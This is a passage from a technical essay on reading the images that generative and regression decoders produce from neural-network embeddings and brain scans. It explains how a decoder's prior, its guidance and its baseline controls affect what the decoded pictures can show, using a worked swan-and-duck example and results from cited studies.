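The paper supports the shuffling result with example pictures but doesn't report how often shuffled data succeeded. Five independent guesses among 40 equally common subjects would include the right one 12% of the time, so the successful examples could be a minority of the results from shuffled data. They show that selection can produce a convincing picture from shuffled data, but not that most published pictures arose this way. The method that did best on the second dataset came from Kamitani's laboratory, so the comparison would be worth repeating elsewhere.

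### What carries over to embeddings of neural networks

Decoding images from embeddings avoids some of the problems of decoding them from brain scans. Brain scans are noisy, and a program has to estimate image features from them by regression before it can generate an image. An embedding is known exactly, and the decoder receives it directly.

Training data are also far scarcer for brains than for embeddings. Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, used a dataset with only 1,200 training images, fewer than the number of features to predict. They show that an ordinary linear regression can only predict weighted sums of the training images' features. It can't predict a new image's features if they don't fit such a sum, however good the brain data are. With embeddings, anyone can make another training pair by running the encoder on another image. More pairs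 don't solve every problem, since each detailed embedding still comes with only one image, but they remove the main reason shuffled brain data gave such familiar pictures.

The decoder's prior is also a problem when the input is exact features instead of brain data. Shirakawa and colleagues tested this by computing the features of each test photograph directly and giving them to the image generators. The pictures showed the right kind of scene but often looked quite different from the photograph. In a second method, Brain-Diffuser, pictures generated from CLIP features clearly differed from the originals, while pictures generated from a more detailed set of features stayed close. Because the input was exact, noise can't explain the differences. Either the CLIP features lacked the visual detail or the generator failed to use it, and in both cases the generator supplied realistic detail of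 its own.

A researcher can easily measure how well a decoder does without information about the image by giving it the wrong embedding. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, did this with a decoder that answers questions instead of drawing. They trained a small language model on about 738,000 conversations about images, giving it only the text and the embedding of each image. On 900 test questions, it scored 32.9% with the right embedding. It scored 21.1% with the embedding of another image and 20.3% with a row of zeros. A model trained on the text alone scored 22.0%. Without these controls, a reader couldn't tell that nearly two-thirds of the 32.9% required no information about the image. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports a similar result for programs that describe a language model's internal activity in words.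 On some tasks, the program could have worked out everything in its descriptions from the model's input text.

Researchers can mislead themselves by interpreting decoded images before running a control. In *Do You Remember?*, Yu, Zheng and Yu (2026) decoded the internal states of a language model that had processed images of faces. They saw blurred outlines of faces and at first concluded that the model had kept the general structure. They then trained two decoders of the same design, one on the data that entered the language model and one on its internal states. The first produced clear faces and the second produced only noise, so they attributed the earlier outlines to the decoder's prior. They also concluded that the internal states hold almost no recoverable visual information, which the experiment doesn't establish. A well-trained decoder should still produce a typical face from useless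 input, so the noise suggests that the second decoder had not learned to produce faces.

### Swans and clear skies

Suppose the original photograph shows a swan under a clear sky, and so do all ten samples decoded from its embedding. We can compare two explanations for each attribute. The embedding may fix the attribute, so that every sample has to match, or the embedding may have no effect on the attribute, so that the decoder draws it as often as it appears in the whole set of images.

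For the sky, ten matches are certain under the first explanation and have probability 0.95^10, or 60%, under the second. The likelihood ratio is (1/0.95)^10 = 1.67, so ten matching skies are only weak evidence for the first explanation. For the species, the ratio is 2^10 = 1,024 if the draws are independent. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's terms, k_eff is 1.05 for a clear sky and 2 for a swan, and a single sample can multiply the odds by at most k_eff.

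More samples would help less than it seems. A hundred clear skies would give a ratio of 169, but only if the decoder draws a clear sky 95% of the time when the embedding doesn't affect the sky. If the true figure is 99%, the ratio falls to 2.7. Choosing an unusual original is more efficient. If the photograph has an overcast sky, as only 5% of the set do, a single overcast sample gives a ratio of 20.

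The figure of 1,024 depends on independence, which fresh starting noise doesn't guarantee. A decoder might have a fault that makes it draw a swan for this particular embedding every time, although the embedding doesn't specify the species. All ten matches would then have one cause and count as a single match, with a ratio of 2. For less extreme cases, Kamitani and Shirakawa give an approximate formula for the number of independent results that n correlated ones are worth:

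n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ϱ)

Here ϱ is the correlation between any two results. If it is only 0.1, ten samples provide about as much evidence as five independent ones, and the ratio drops from 1,024 to roughly 38. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, so it is only a rough guide for yes-or-no attributes such as species.

### Replies to the sceptics

The best reply to this view is that a control is needed, but some methods pass one. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) collects results from a test in which people chose which of two reconstructions better matched a target image. The same method had made both reconstructions, one of them from a different pattern of brain activity, so people couldn't find the right one just by picking the more realistic image. For images that the participants in the scanner had seen, people chose correctly 80% of the time with Brain-Diffuser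 and 84% with MindEye1, but were at chance with Takagi and Nishimoto's method. Shirakawa and colleagues had criticised Brain-Diffuser, but it did better overall than the method from Kamitani's laboratory, which scored 75%. Brain-Diffuser's pictures clearly depend on brain activity, although people could sometimes have chosen correctly from the type of scene alone.

Many findings from decoded embeddings also came with some kind of control. In the greyscale experiment by Bordes and colleagues, for example, samples from the unaltered photograph were the control. Strange pictures can also be good evidence. A decoder would rarely draw parrot-coloured vehicles from its prior, so the colours in the samples from their partly trained model almost certainly came from the embedding. The sceptics' argument is strongest for ordinary-looking pictures.

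Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge limits to their framework. It matters less where an independent check is easy to run and hard to fool, as with a computer-checked proof. It also assumes that genuine results nearly always look convincing, which may not hold under a strict test. If a decoded swan has to face the same way as the original, even an ideal decoder fails half the time, because the embedding doesn't specify the direction. The numerator is then 0.5, and a failure doesn't mean that the embedding lacks information about the species. They add that even a picture that is worthless as evidence can suggest hypotheses.

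The size of the phantom evidence is less reliable than the likelihood ratio because it depends on N, the number of pictures the viewer supposedly has in mind, and a careful researcher would never assume odds of one in N. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept this, and say that phantom evidence measures a gap between a result and its audience, not a property of the research. They also acknowledge that there are several ways to count effective options, and that theirs gives the lowest count and so the largest gap. There is still the same reason to measure the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which needs no estimate of N. To measure it for an image decoder, researchers have to choose which inputs to substitute for the embedding.

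"Not T" can also cover several explanations, and a likelihood ratio tests only the one the researcher chose. The "swan" embedding raises the probability of water from 70% to 90%, so ten samples from it will all show water 35% of the time. When they do, the ratio favours the claim that the embedding fixes the water over the claim that it has no effect on it, by a factor of (1/0.7)^10, or 35, although both claims are wrong. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore ask researchers to report, along with the result, which alternative their control represents.

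## The view that the decoder should not be a generative model

If a generative decoder can draw a convincing swan from an embedding that holds no information about swans, one remedy is to use a regression decoder instead. It returns a single image for each embedding and blurs the details that the embedding doesn't determine. A blurred image is harder to interpret than a sharp one, but less likely to mislead.

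### Why squared error turns unknown details into blur

Training on squared error pushes a decoder towards the average of the feasible images, as the example of the black or white pixel showed. The general argument is short. Let x be the value of a pixel in the original image, a the value that the decoder outputs, and m the mean of x under p(x|z). Then

E[(x − a)² | z] = Var(x|z) + (a − m)²

where E stands for the average and Var(x|z) is the variance, the average squared distance of x from m. The decoder can't change the variance, which depends only on how much the embedding leaves open. It can only reduce the other term, which is zero when a = m.

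An ideal generative decoder does worse by this measure. Its output is a random draw from p(x|z), so it varies around m as much as the original does, and its average squared error is 2 Var(x|z), exactly twice the minimum. The extra error comes from producing a realistic picture instead of m.

Suppose every swan in the running example sits in the same place, with its white head to the left or right of its body. Let white be 1 and the background 0.4. At each of the two possible head positions, half of the feasible images have the value 1 and half have 0.4, so the decoder outputs the average, 0.7. The decoded image therefore has a solid body and two faint heads, each standing out from the background half as much as a real one. This one image shows that the embedding doesn't determine which way the swan faces, whereas a generative decoder would need several samples to show it.

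### The frame decoder in V-JEPA 2

*V-JEPA 2* trained a regression decoder on videos of robot arms. The frozen encoder processed clips of four frames, and the decoder turned the embedding of each frame into a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. The decoder was a simple network that handled each frame separately, to make it more useful for interpreting the model. It had no access to neighbouring frames and couldn't use them to smooth out a jerky movement, so any smooth movement in the pictures has to come from the embeddings.

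Pictures decoded from the embeddings of the camera's frames showed the parts of the scene that matter for controlling the arm, but the background was blurry compared with the frames themselves. In pictures decoded from the world model's predictions, the arm moved correctly and the shelf behind it stayed put, although by the last frame the cup was slightly too low.

The researchers also gave the world model the same arm movements twice, once with the gripper closed and once with it open. When the gripper was open, the cup stayed where it was. The decoder has no random input, so the difference between the two sets of pictures must come from the predictions.

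The blurry background is harder to interpret. The researchers attribute the blur partly to the decoder's low capacity, so it doesn't show that the encoder discarded the background. The formula above describes the best possible decoder, and a real decoder adds more blur.

### How LePlanner separates the decoder's errors from the world model's

Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) took more care over this problem in *LePlanner*. LePlanner is a controller that chooses actions by running LeWorldModel's predictions forward. It works only with embeddings of 192 numbers, so the team trained decoders to show what it was planning. The decoders play no part in choosing actions.

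The team trained a separate decoder for each of two simulated tasks. In TwoRooms, an agent has to go through a doorway to reach a target. In PushT, the agent has to push a T-shaped block into a given position. The team doesn't report the decoders' training loss, but each decoder returns one image per embedding, and the team judges the decoder by squared error.

Their figures have three rows: the actual frames, the frames after a pass through the encoder and decoder, and the decoded predictions. They label the middle row "re-encoded", but it contains ordinary reconstructions that have not been passed through the encoder again. They advise comparing the reconstructions with the actual frames before looking at the predictions. Only a difference between the predictions and the reconstructions is then evidence of an error in the world model.

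In the TwoRooms example, the reconstructions match the actual frames throughout. The predictions are accurate for the first block of five actions, but then the predicted agent gets stuck at the dividing wall while the real one goes through the doorway. The squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings also jumps from 0.101 to 1.85, although Bansal and colleagues warn that the later blocks aren't directly comparable with the first because they were incomplete. In PushT, this distance grows gradually from 0.009 to 0.074 over five blocks, and the predicted T stays close to the real one.

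They go too far in attributing any difference between the actual frames and the reconstructions to the decoder alone, because the encoder may have dropped the detail first. If the decoder learned only from embeddings of real frames, decoding a predicted embedding unlike any of those could also cause errors that the reconstructions wouldn't reveal. The distances between embeddings are a useful second check because they don't involve the decoder.

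The team also compared each decoder with the average of all frames, which is what an ideal regression decoder would output if its input carried no information. This comparison is therefore the kind of control that Kamitani and Shirakawa ask for.

| Decoder and test frames | Decoder's squared error | Mean image's squared error | Ratio | Share of pixel variance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms, held-out episodes | 0.000006 | 0.0019 | 324 | 99.7% |
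| PushT, individual frames set aside | 0.00068 | 0.0048 | 7.1 | 86% |
| PushT, 256 fresh frames | 0.0013 | 0.0047 | 3.7 | 73% |

The last column is calculated from the ratio r as 1 − 1/r. On new frames, no decoder can have an average error below the variance that the embedding leaves unexplained, so the embedding contains at least the share that the decoder recovers. The other 27% for fresh PushT frames may be missing from the embedding, or the decoder may have failed to use it.

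The two PushT results probably differ because of near-duplicate frames. When researchers hold out individual frames, almost identical ones from the same episode can stay in the training set, and the decoder can reproduce details it memorised from them.

Bansal and colleagues treat the TwoRooms pictures as evidence about the world model. In the PushT pictures, they consider only the position of objects and the rough geometry, and say that the decoder is not good enough "to treat blur as evidence about the model". This weakens the case for regression decoders, which relied on blur to show what the embedding does not specify, because blur shows this only when the decoder is close to ideal.

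Even the PushT decoder was good enough for a viewer to follow the planning. LePlanner revises a rough initial plan three times, and the team decoded the predicted final state after each revision. In TwoRooms, the decoded state moved visibly towards the goal as the distance between the predicted state and the goal's embedding fell from 1.30 to 0.19. In PushT, the distance fell from 0.12 to 0.03, almost entirely in the first revision.

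### What an average adds and what it hides

An average depends on the prior just as a sample does, because p(x|z) weights the feasible images by how common they are. Given "swan", the average image shows a clear sky at 95% strength and water at 90%. Both look almost solid, so a viewer who assumed the embedding encodes everything that looks solid would be wrong about the sky, which the embedding does not affect.

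Subtracting the average of all the pictures would correct this. The sky is the same in both averages, so it would disappear, while the water would remain at 20% strength, the difference between 90% and 70%. A regression decoder therefore needs a control as much as a generative one does, but a single mean image is enough.

An average can also hide what the embedding does contain. Suppose the swan could be in any of 20 separate places, and the encoder records the species but not the place. Each place then contains a swan in 5% of the feasible images, so the average shows 20 swans at 5% of their normal contrast. The embedding fully specifies the species, but nobody could tell this from the average. A generative decoder would draw a clear swan in every sample, in varying places. Similarly, the style of Nash and colleagues' handwritten digits was visible in the samples but not in the blurred average.

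Small details can disappear from the decoded image even when the embedding determines them exactly. A detail of 10 by 10 pixels covers 0.2% of a 224 by 224 frame, so a decoder with limited capacity can leave it out with little increase in its error.

*Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that pixel accuracy does not guarantee recognisable content. The researchers reconstructed photographs from EEG, recordings of electrical activity at the scalp. When they decoded a predicted spatial layout directly, with no random noise, the pictures had a pixel correlation of 0.335 with the originals. But when they compared the pictures using Inception, an image-recognition network, each picture resembled the right photograph more than a wrong one only 50.7% of the time, hardly better than chance.

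With three denoising steps, the pixel correlation fell to 0.274 but the success rate rose to 79.4%. The comparison isn't entirely fair to direct decoding, because the denoising method also used a prediction of the photograph's content. But it shows that a picture can score well on pixel correlation while giving a viewer almost no information about the subject.

### How training for realism brings invention back

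Blur is a nuisance to anyone who wants attractive pictures, so many decoders that return one image learn from other measures of error. Zheng and colleagues trained the decoder in their representation autoencoder (RAE) to minimise

L1(x̂, x) + ω_L · LPIPS(x̂, x) + ω_G λ · GAN(x̂, x)

where x̂ is the decoded image and ω_L, ω_G and λ set the weights of the terms.

L1 is the average absolute difference between pixels. Its best output for each pixel is the median of the feasible values, whereas the best output for squared error is the mean. Suppose 60% of the swans faced left instead of 50%. Squared error would still produce two faint heads, one slightly stronger than the other. L1 would produce a solid white head facing left and plain background on the other side, with no trace of the 40% that faced right.

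The LPIPS term compares features instead of pixels. Blurred feathers have different features from sharp ones, so this term rewards texture. The GAN term penalises pictures that don't look like real photographs. No real photograph shows a swan with two faint heads, so the decoder gets a lower loss by drawing one head, even if it has no information about which way the head should face.

This combination makes it hard to tell encoded details from invented ones. The decoder gives the same picture every time, so the invented head looks sharp and always faces the same way, and the viewer has no blur or variation as a warning.

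The usual score for such decoders, rFID, doesn't help either, because it measures the statistical distance between a set of reconstructions and a set of real images, without comparing each reconstruction with its own original. Zheng and colleagues' three main encoders scored between 0.16 and 0.53, where lower is better, against 0.62 for a standard compression network. But a decoder that drew half of the swans facing the wrong way could still score well if the swans looked real.

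What a decoder has to invent also depends on which encoder layers it receives. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave the decoder the sum of the encoder's last k layers instead of only the last one. This greatly improved reconstruction without retraining the encoder or increasing the size of the decoder's input. Earlier layers keep finer spatial structure, while later ones emphasise the overall meaning of the scene. A detail that a decoder blurs or invents from the last layer alone may therefore still exist in earlier layers.

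### Why RoboJEPA needs a generative decoder

Sometimes the decoder is meant to invent content. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained robot world models that predict the embeddings of future frames five times a second, and wanted to watch the predictions as video at 20 frames a second. The encoder processes only every fourth frame, so the decoder has to generate the three frames in between. They chose a diffusion decoder because a regression decoder would blur together all the ways the arm could have moved.

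They use the decoder only for visualisation. They trained it on the embeddings of real frames, and the world model receives no training signal from it. The decoder also supports guidance, but they normally leave guidance off because they consider that setting "the most faithful for visualization".

Each embedding here is a grid of 300 vectors of 1,664 numbers each, which is more than twice as many numbers as the 240-by-320 colour frame it describes. Zholus and colleagues found that two denoising steps were enough, although the decoder had trained with 1,000 noise levels. They believe this is because the embeddings determine most of the appearance and leave p(x|z) "nearly unimodal", meaning concentrated around a single picture.

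The explanation is plausible because a diffusion decoder's first estimate is a blurred average, and two steps give the decoder little chance to move away from it. If the embedding left much of the image undetermined, the result would probably be blurry. When p(x|z) is narrow, a sample and the average are nearly the same picture, so the choice between the two kinds of decoder hardly matters. The choice matters far more for LeWorldModel, whose embedding is 192 numbers.

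The frames in between differ because the encoder never processed them. Little moves in them, since encoded frames are only a fifth of a second apart, but the gripper could briefly touch an object in that time. Someone who wants to know whether the world model predicted the contact should look at every fourth frame, because only those correspond to embeddings.

### Decoding one embedding under weaker and stronger priors

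A possible compromise is to decode the same embedding several times with priors of different strengths, and to trust only the details that appear in every image. A detail that comes from the prior should change or disappear when the prior's strength changes.

Li and colleagues did this with embeddings predicted from EEG. They used three methods, each of which searches for an image whose embedding is close to the target:

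- Pixel optimisation starts with random colours and adjusts each pixel directly, here over 2,500 steps. Apart from the encoder itself, almost nothing favours a realistic image.
- A deep image prior adjusts the weights of an untrained network that outputs the image, here over 3,000 steps. As *Image Modeling* (2026) explains, the structure of such a network acts as a prior before it has learned from any images. This prior weakens if the process runs too long, because the network can eventually fit noise as well.
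- Guided diffusion steers a generator already trained on photographs towards the target embedding, much as Shirahama and colleagues did, here over 1,000 denoising steps.

Li and colleagues added a fourth picture from their own reconstruction method, which uses a more powerful generator. The pictures became more natural as the prior grew stronger, but they kept content from the EEG prediction, in one example a dalmatian with stripes. A generator trained on photographs would be unlikely to give a dalmatian stripes unless something in its input led it to, so the stripes are good evidence about the predicted embedding, and also evidence that the prediction was wrong. They conclude that the generator shows what the EEG model predicted and does not restore the photograph the person saw.

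They also used the deep image prior to compare encoders. Pictures decoded from OpenCLIP's embeddings showed parts of objects, those from two other encoders showed colour and texture, and those from DINOv2 showed contours. The same differences appeared when they decoded embeddings predicted from EEG instead of embeddings of the photographs.

The examples come from only four photographs and one participant, and the team averaged 80 recordings for each photograph. They chose the photographs from eight that their system had identified correctly, partly by how well another encoder's embeddings of them decoded, but they included failed decodings from EEG. They warn that a stronger prior can change the identity, pose or layout of what a picture shows, and that the examples are not a ranking of the encoders by how much information they preserve. The methods also differ in more than their priors.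 Guided diffusion, for example, had an extra penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

*Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (2026) tests a mismatched prior in image restoration. It uses a generator trained on bedrooms to restore a photograph of a face that has most of its pixels hidden and noise added to the rest. Early in the process, the picture had the straight edges and box-like shapes of a bedroom. These faded as the program fitted the remaining pixels, and a face appeared. The face must have come from the pixels, because the generator had learned to draw bedrooms. This works only when the data are informative enough to overcome the prior, and an embedding is a less direct record of an image than a set of its pixels.

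Changing the prior can reveal that an attribute came from the decoder only if the two priors differ in that attribute. In the swan example, suppose a second decoder learned from pictures in which only 10% of the skies were clear, for swans and ducks alike. Given "swan", both decoders would always draw a swan, but the proportion of clear skies would fall from 95% to 10%, which shows that the sky came from the prior. If both training sets had clear skies in 95% of their pictures, the proportion would stay the same and the clear sky would seem to be encoded. A stronger prior doesn't necessarily differ from a weaker one in the attribute under test.

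A detail missing from a pixel-optimised picture may still be encoded in the embedding. Even when the embedding specifies a swan, a search with little or no prior can end in a pattern that has the right embedding but that no person would recognise as a swan, because the search, unlike the encoder's feasible set, is not limited to realistic images.

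## Comparing samples drawn with the embedding and without it

Researchers can test whether an embedding affects the sky in its decoded pictures by counting the clear skies in samples drawn with the embedding and in samples drawn without it. The count from samples drawn without it is the control that Kamitani and Shirakawa ask for.

### The procedure

The test starts with a list of attributes, each phrased as a question with a definite answer, such as "Is there water behind the bird?" Researchers should write the list before they see the samples they will count, because an attribute chosen for looking stable in one set of samples will also test as stable on that set. They can still use one batch to discover unexpected attributes, as long as they test those on a fresh batch.

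They then draw K₁ pictures from the embedding and K₀ from a baseline, shuffle them together, and have someone label each picture without knowing which set it came from. If the attribute appears with frequency p₁ in the first set and p₀ in the second, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/K₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/K₀ )

The true frequency of water is 90% in pictures drawn with the "swan" embedding and 70% in pictures drawn without it. With seven pictures in each set, the standard error of the difference is 21 percentage points, about as large as the difference. With 50 in each, it is 7.7 points. An unconditional baseline is the same for every embedding, so researchers can draw it once and make it large. With 1,000 baseline pictures and 50 from "swan", the standard error falls to 4.5 points, and the effect on water is clear. Testing a long list of attributes requires a stricter threshold,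 because out of 20 attributes that the embedding doesn't affect, on average one will pass the usual 5% test by chance.

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, drew 512 pictures from a text-to-image generator for each prompt and asked a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about pictures, which way the subject faced. They allowed the answer "no clear direction" and repeated the question for a mirrored copy, so any left-right bias in the model cancelled out. They also used the same 512 starting noises in every setting, so they could count how many individual pictures changed label between settings. Their percentages leave out pictures without a confident label, which could bias a comparison with a baseline if one set has more ambiguous pictures than the other.

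### What to put in place of the embedding

Many diffusion decoders can run without their usual input because they were trained with a technique from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), which replaces the input with a fixed "null" signal for a small share of the training images. The share was 10% for the image generators that Plocher, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) trained for *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* Pictures drawn with the null signal estimate the decoder's prior directly. However, Pfrommer and colleagues point out that such pictures are much less realistic than conditional ones, and a labeller may not recognise water in a poor picture.

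A row of zeros is easier to supply, but a decoder that wasn't trained with zeros as its null signal has never received such an input and may draw anything. This baseline can show whether the decoder responds to its input at all, but not how common an attribute is under the prior.

The embeddings of other, randomly picked images are usually the best substitute. The decoder was trained on such inputs, and with an ideal decoder they give the prior exactly, because averaging p(x|z) over all embeddings gives p(x). Each baseline picture needs its own random embedding, which the program keeps for the whole denoising run. If every baseline picture came from one "duck" embedding, water would appear in 50% of them instead of 70%. *No Training, No Problem* (2024) similarly uses random inputs to replace a separately trained null signal. It reports a slight preference for real inputs, such as random class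 labels, over random noise, because real inputs are closer to the training data.

Bordes and colleagues also built an unconditional generator from their decoder by drawing embeddings from a smoothed version of the embedding distribution and decoding each one. The statistical distance between its pictures and real photographs was 19.0, compared with 26.8 for ADM, the generator they started from. A baseline of this kind can therefore produce more realistic pictures than a model that uses no embedding.

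Researchers can also draw the baseline from other images of the same category, to test whether the embedding records anything about its own image beyond the category. In the swan and duck example, with an ideal decoder, the baselines compare with "swan" as follows:

| Input | What the comparison with "swan" tests | Swan | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| The embedding "swan" | | 100% | 90% |
| Null signal | Whether the embedding changes what the decoder draws by default | 50% | 70% |
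| Row of zeros | Whether the decoder responds to its input at all | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |
| Embeddings of random images | Whether this embedding differs from a typical one | 50% | 70% |
| Embeddings of other swans | Whether the embedding records more than the species | 100% | 90% |

The last baseline matches "swan" on both attributes because this encoder records only the species. If the encoder had also recorded the direction of the head, the samples from one left-facing swan would all face left, while half the samples from other swans would face right.

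The gap between a decoder and its baseline is a poor way to rank two models. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) measured how much an image helps language models predict text such as captions. The model with a frozen image encoder gained more from the image than models without an encoder, but it also predicted worse when the image was missing. The gain therefore reflects both what a model gets from the image and how much it depends on having one. An image decoder could have the same problem if it draws badly without an embedding.

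### How much of the variation the embedding explains

The comparison so far concerns one embedding. To describe an encoder, researchers can ask how much of an attribute's variation across all images its embeddings explain. Let a be 1 if an image has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. For a given embedding, the variance of a is

Var(a|z) = E[a²|z] − (E[a|z])²

Averaging this over all embeddings gives E[Var(a|z)] = E[a²] − E[(E[a|z])²], while the overall variance is Var(a) = E[a²] − (E[a])². Subtracting the first from the second cancels E[a²] and leaves the variance of E[a|z]. This result is the law of total variance:

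Var(a) = E[Var(a|z)] + Var(E[a|z])

The first term on the right is the variation that remains among images with the same embedding. The second is the variation between embeddings. Dividing the second term by the total gives the explained share:

explained share = 1 − E[Var(a|z)] / Var(a)

The share is 1 if the embedding always determines the attribute. For a yes-or-no attribute, the share is 0 only if the attribute is equally common for every embedding. A yes-or-no attribute with frequency p has variance p(1 − p), so the shares in the running example can be calculated from the frequencies.

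| | All pictures | Given "swan" | Given "duck" | Average of the two | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Water | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Clear sky | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Head direction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A feature that varies little across samples drawn with the embedding may still come from the decoder. The sky varies less across "swan" samples than the water does, with a variance of 0.0475 against 0.09. But the embedding contains no information about the sky, which varies just as little without it. It does contain some information about the water, which depends partly on the species.

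To estimate the share, researchers draw several samples from each of many embeddings, and they must correct for chance differences between the embeddings' averages. With seven samples per embedding, the proportion of heads facing left would differ between embeddings by luck alone. Without the correction, head direction would get a share of about 1/7, or 14%. Researchers can avoid this error by calculating the variance within each group of seven with the usual divisor of six and using that variance in the formula for the share.

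### A measure for a single image

The explained share is an average over embeddings, so it doesn't measure how much information one particular embedding gives. Comparing the variance for that embedding with the variance for all pictures doesn't measure this either, because an embedding can give information about the background and still make it harder to guess. For example, water appears in 70% of all pictures but in 50% of the samples given "duck", so its variance rises from 0.21 to 0.25.

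The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the two sets of frequencies instead:

KL(p(a|z) || p(a)) = Σ p(a|z) log₂ [ p(a|z) / p(a) ]

The sum runs over the possible values of the attribute, and the result is in bits. It is 0 if the embedding leaves the frequencies unchanged and positive otherwise. For the species, "swan" gives log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. For water, it gives

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.17 bits

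and "duck" gives 0.13 bits. The sky and the direction of the head give 0 for both embeddings. The divergence also works for attributes with more than two values, where the explained share can miss an effect. If swans always stood in the centre of the picture and ducks stood equally often at the left and right edges, the average position would be the same for both species. The explained share would be 0, but the divergence would not.

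### When a decoder ignores part of the embedding

Both measures describe the decoder's samples. They describe the embedding only as far as those samples follow p(x|z).

Suppose a poorly trained decoder uses the embedding for half of its samples and draws the rest from the prior. It draws a swan 75% of the time when given "swan" and 25% of the time when given "duck". The explained share for species falls from 1 to 0.25, because halving the difference between the two averages divides their variance by four. The share for water falls from 0.19 to 0.05, which would be hard to detect. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a decoder that receives no information from the encoder becomes an unconditional generator. All of that decoder's shares are 0.

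Modern decoders may rely on few of the numbers they receive. In *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined generators that draw pictures from class labels. Each generator turns the label and the noise level into a vector of 1,152 numbers, and only 10 to 20 of these were large. In one generator, setting the 448 smallest to zero raised the statistical distance from real images only from 7.17 to 7.21, but removing the eight largest ruined the pictures.

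Pham and colleagues also removed 762 of the numbers, about two-thirds, and describe quality as largely unaffected. But the distance rose to 9.2, and a score for recognisable, varied pictures fell from 176 to 125, so some of the small numbers affected the pictures. A class label has only 1,000 possible values, so a few numbers are enough to specify it. The vector also contains the noise level, which may account for some of the damage when the largest numbers are removed. In a generator that takes in a person's pose, the magnitude was spread over far more of the vector. The experiments are a reason to check whether a decoder uses fine details of z, but they don't show that decoders of embeddings ignore those details.

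### When invented details look stable

A decoder can also produce too little variety. When each precise embedding is paired with only one training image, a large decoder can memorise the pairs. If it has memorised a swan facing left, it will draw that swan every time it is given the swan's embedding, even if the encoder discarded the direction. Samples drawn from the embeddings of training images would then wrongly suggest that the embedding encodes everything, so researchers should use images that the decoder did not train on.

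A decoder's samples can vary too little even if it hasn't memorised images. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) notes that one family of methods for steering an existing generator towards a target struggles when several distinct answers fit the data. A theorem in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* applies more generally to decoders whose images are consistent with the data they receive. If the samples are too concentrated compared with the width of the set of images that fit the data, such a decoder must add small false details to some images.

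Training several decoders on the same embeddings can expose some invented details. If one decoder always draws the swan facing left and another always draws it facing right, the direction can't come from the embedding. *IRSDE-Despeckle* (2026) used a related check on ultrasound images and found that five separately trained models disagreed more on images where their errors were larger. Agreement is weaker evidence that a detail comes from the embedding, because decoders trained on the same pictures share a prior.

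### Why guidance narrows the samples

Guidance is a common cause of narrow samples. At each denoising step, a decoder with classifier-free guidance estimates the noise twice, once with the embedding and once with the null signal ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = ε(x_t, ∅) + w · [ε(x_t, z) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

With w = 1, this is the ordinary conditional estimate. People often use larger values because they give clearer pictures that match the input better. The original motivation was that guidance would draw images from a distribution proportional to

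p(x) · p(z|x)^w

With an exact embedding, p(z|x) is either 1 or 0 for any clean image. Since 1^w = 1 and 0^w = 0, the distribution is the same for every positive w. If guidance actually sampled from this distribution, its strength would not affect how often the swans face left.

But guidance acts on noised images. While an image is still mostly noise, it only makes some embeddings more likely than others, so p(z|x_t) lies between 0 and 1 and raising it to a power changes it. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved in *What does guidance do?* that this affects the samples, using two classes of points that don't overlap. The intended distribution for these classes is the same at every guidance strength, but as guidance grew stronger, the samples crowded towards the edge of their class furthest from the other class. This happens because adding noise and then raising the probability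 to a power gives a different result from doing the two in the opposite order.

The water in the running example suggests how this would affect a decoded image. Suppose at some stage the noisy picture shows the background but not yet the species. If there is water, the probability that the bird is a swan is 0.45/0.70, or 64%. If there is none, it is 0.05/0.30, or 17%. Guidance towards "swan" therefore favours water. If it acted only at that stage, w = 2 would raise the frequency of water from 90% to 97%. The frequency of clear skies would not change, because a swan is equally likely under a clear or an overcast sky.

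Real generators can also lose variety in attributes that have nothing to do with their input. Pfrommer and colleagues selected prompts for which the unguided pictures split almost evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. As they raised w from 1 to 12, more of the pictures showed the version that the generator drew when they removed the coarse structure from the starting noise. They explain this with a model in which the null signal gives only a crude approximation of the image distribution, so guidance pulls pictures towards a central example. In their model the pull has a limit, and some variety remained in the experiment. They display the five prompts with the largest shifts, so the examples don't establish how common such shifts are.

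*Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) identifies a term missing from ordinary guidance that would keep samples diverse by pushing them apart. For reading embeddings, the simpler remedy is to set w = 1. If the pictures are then too poor to label, researchers can repeat the count at several guidance strengths and distrust any frequency that changes with w. Even unguided samples may vary too little. Of the generators that Plocher and colleagues compared, the one working with DINOv2 features did best without guidance. Its pictures were realistic but covered relatively little of the variety in real photographs.

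### Why the variance of pixels is a poor guide

Labelling attributes takes work, so researchers often map the variance of each pixel across samples instead, to show uncertainty. *High Volume Rate 3D Ultrasound Reconstruction with Diffusion Models* (2025) does this for parts of a scan that the device did not record, and warns that the samples vary only within what the model has learned and may leave out valid images.

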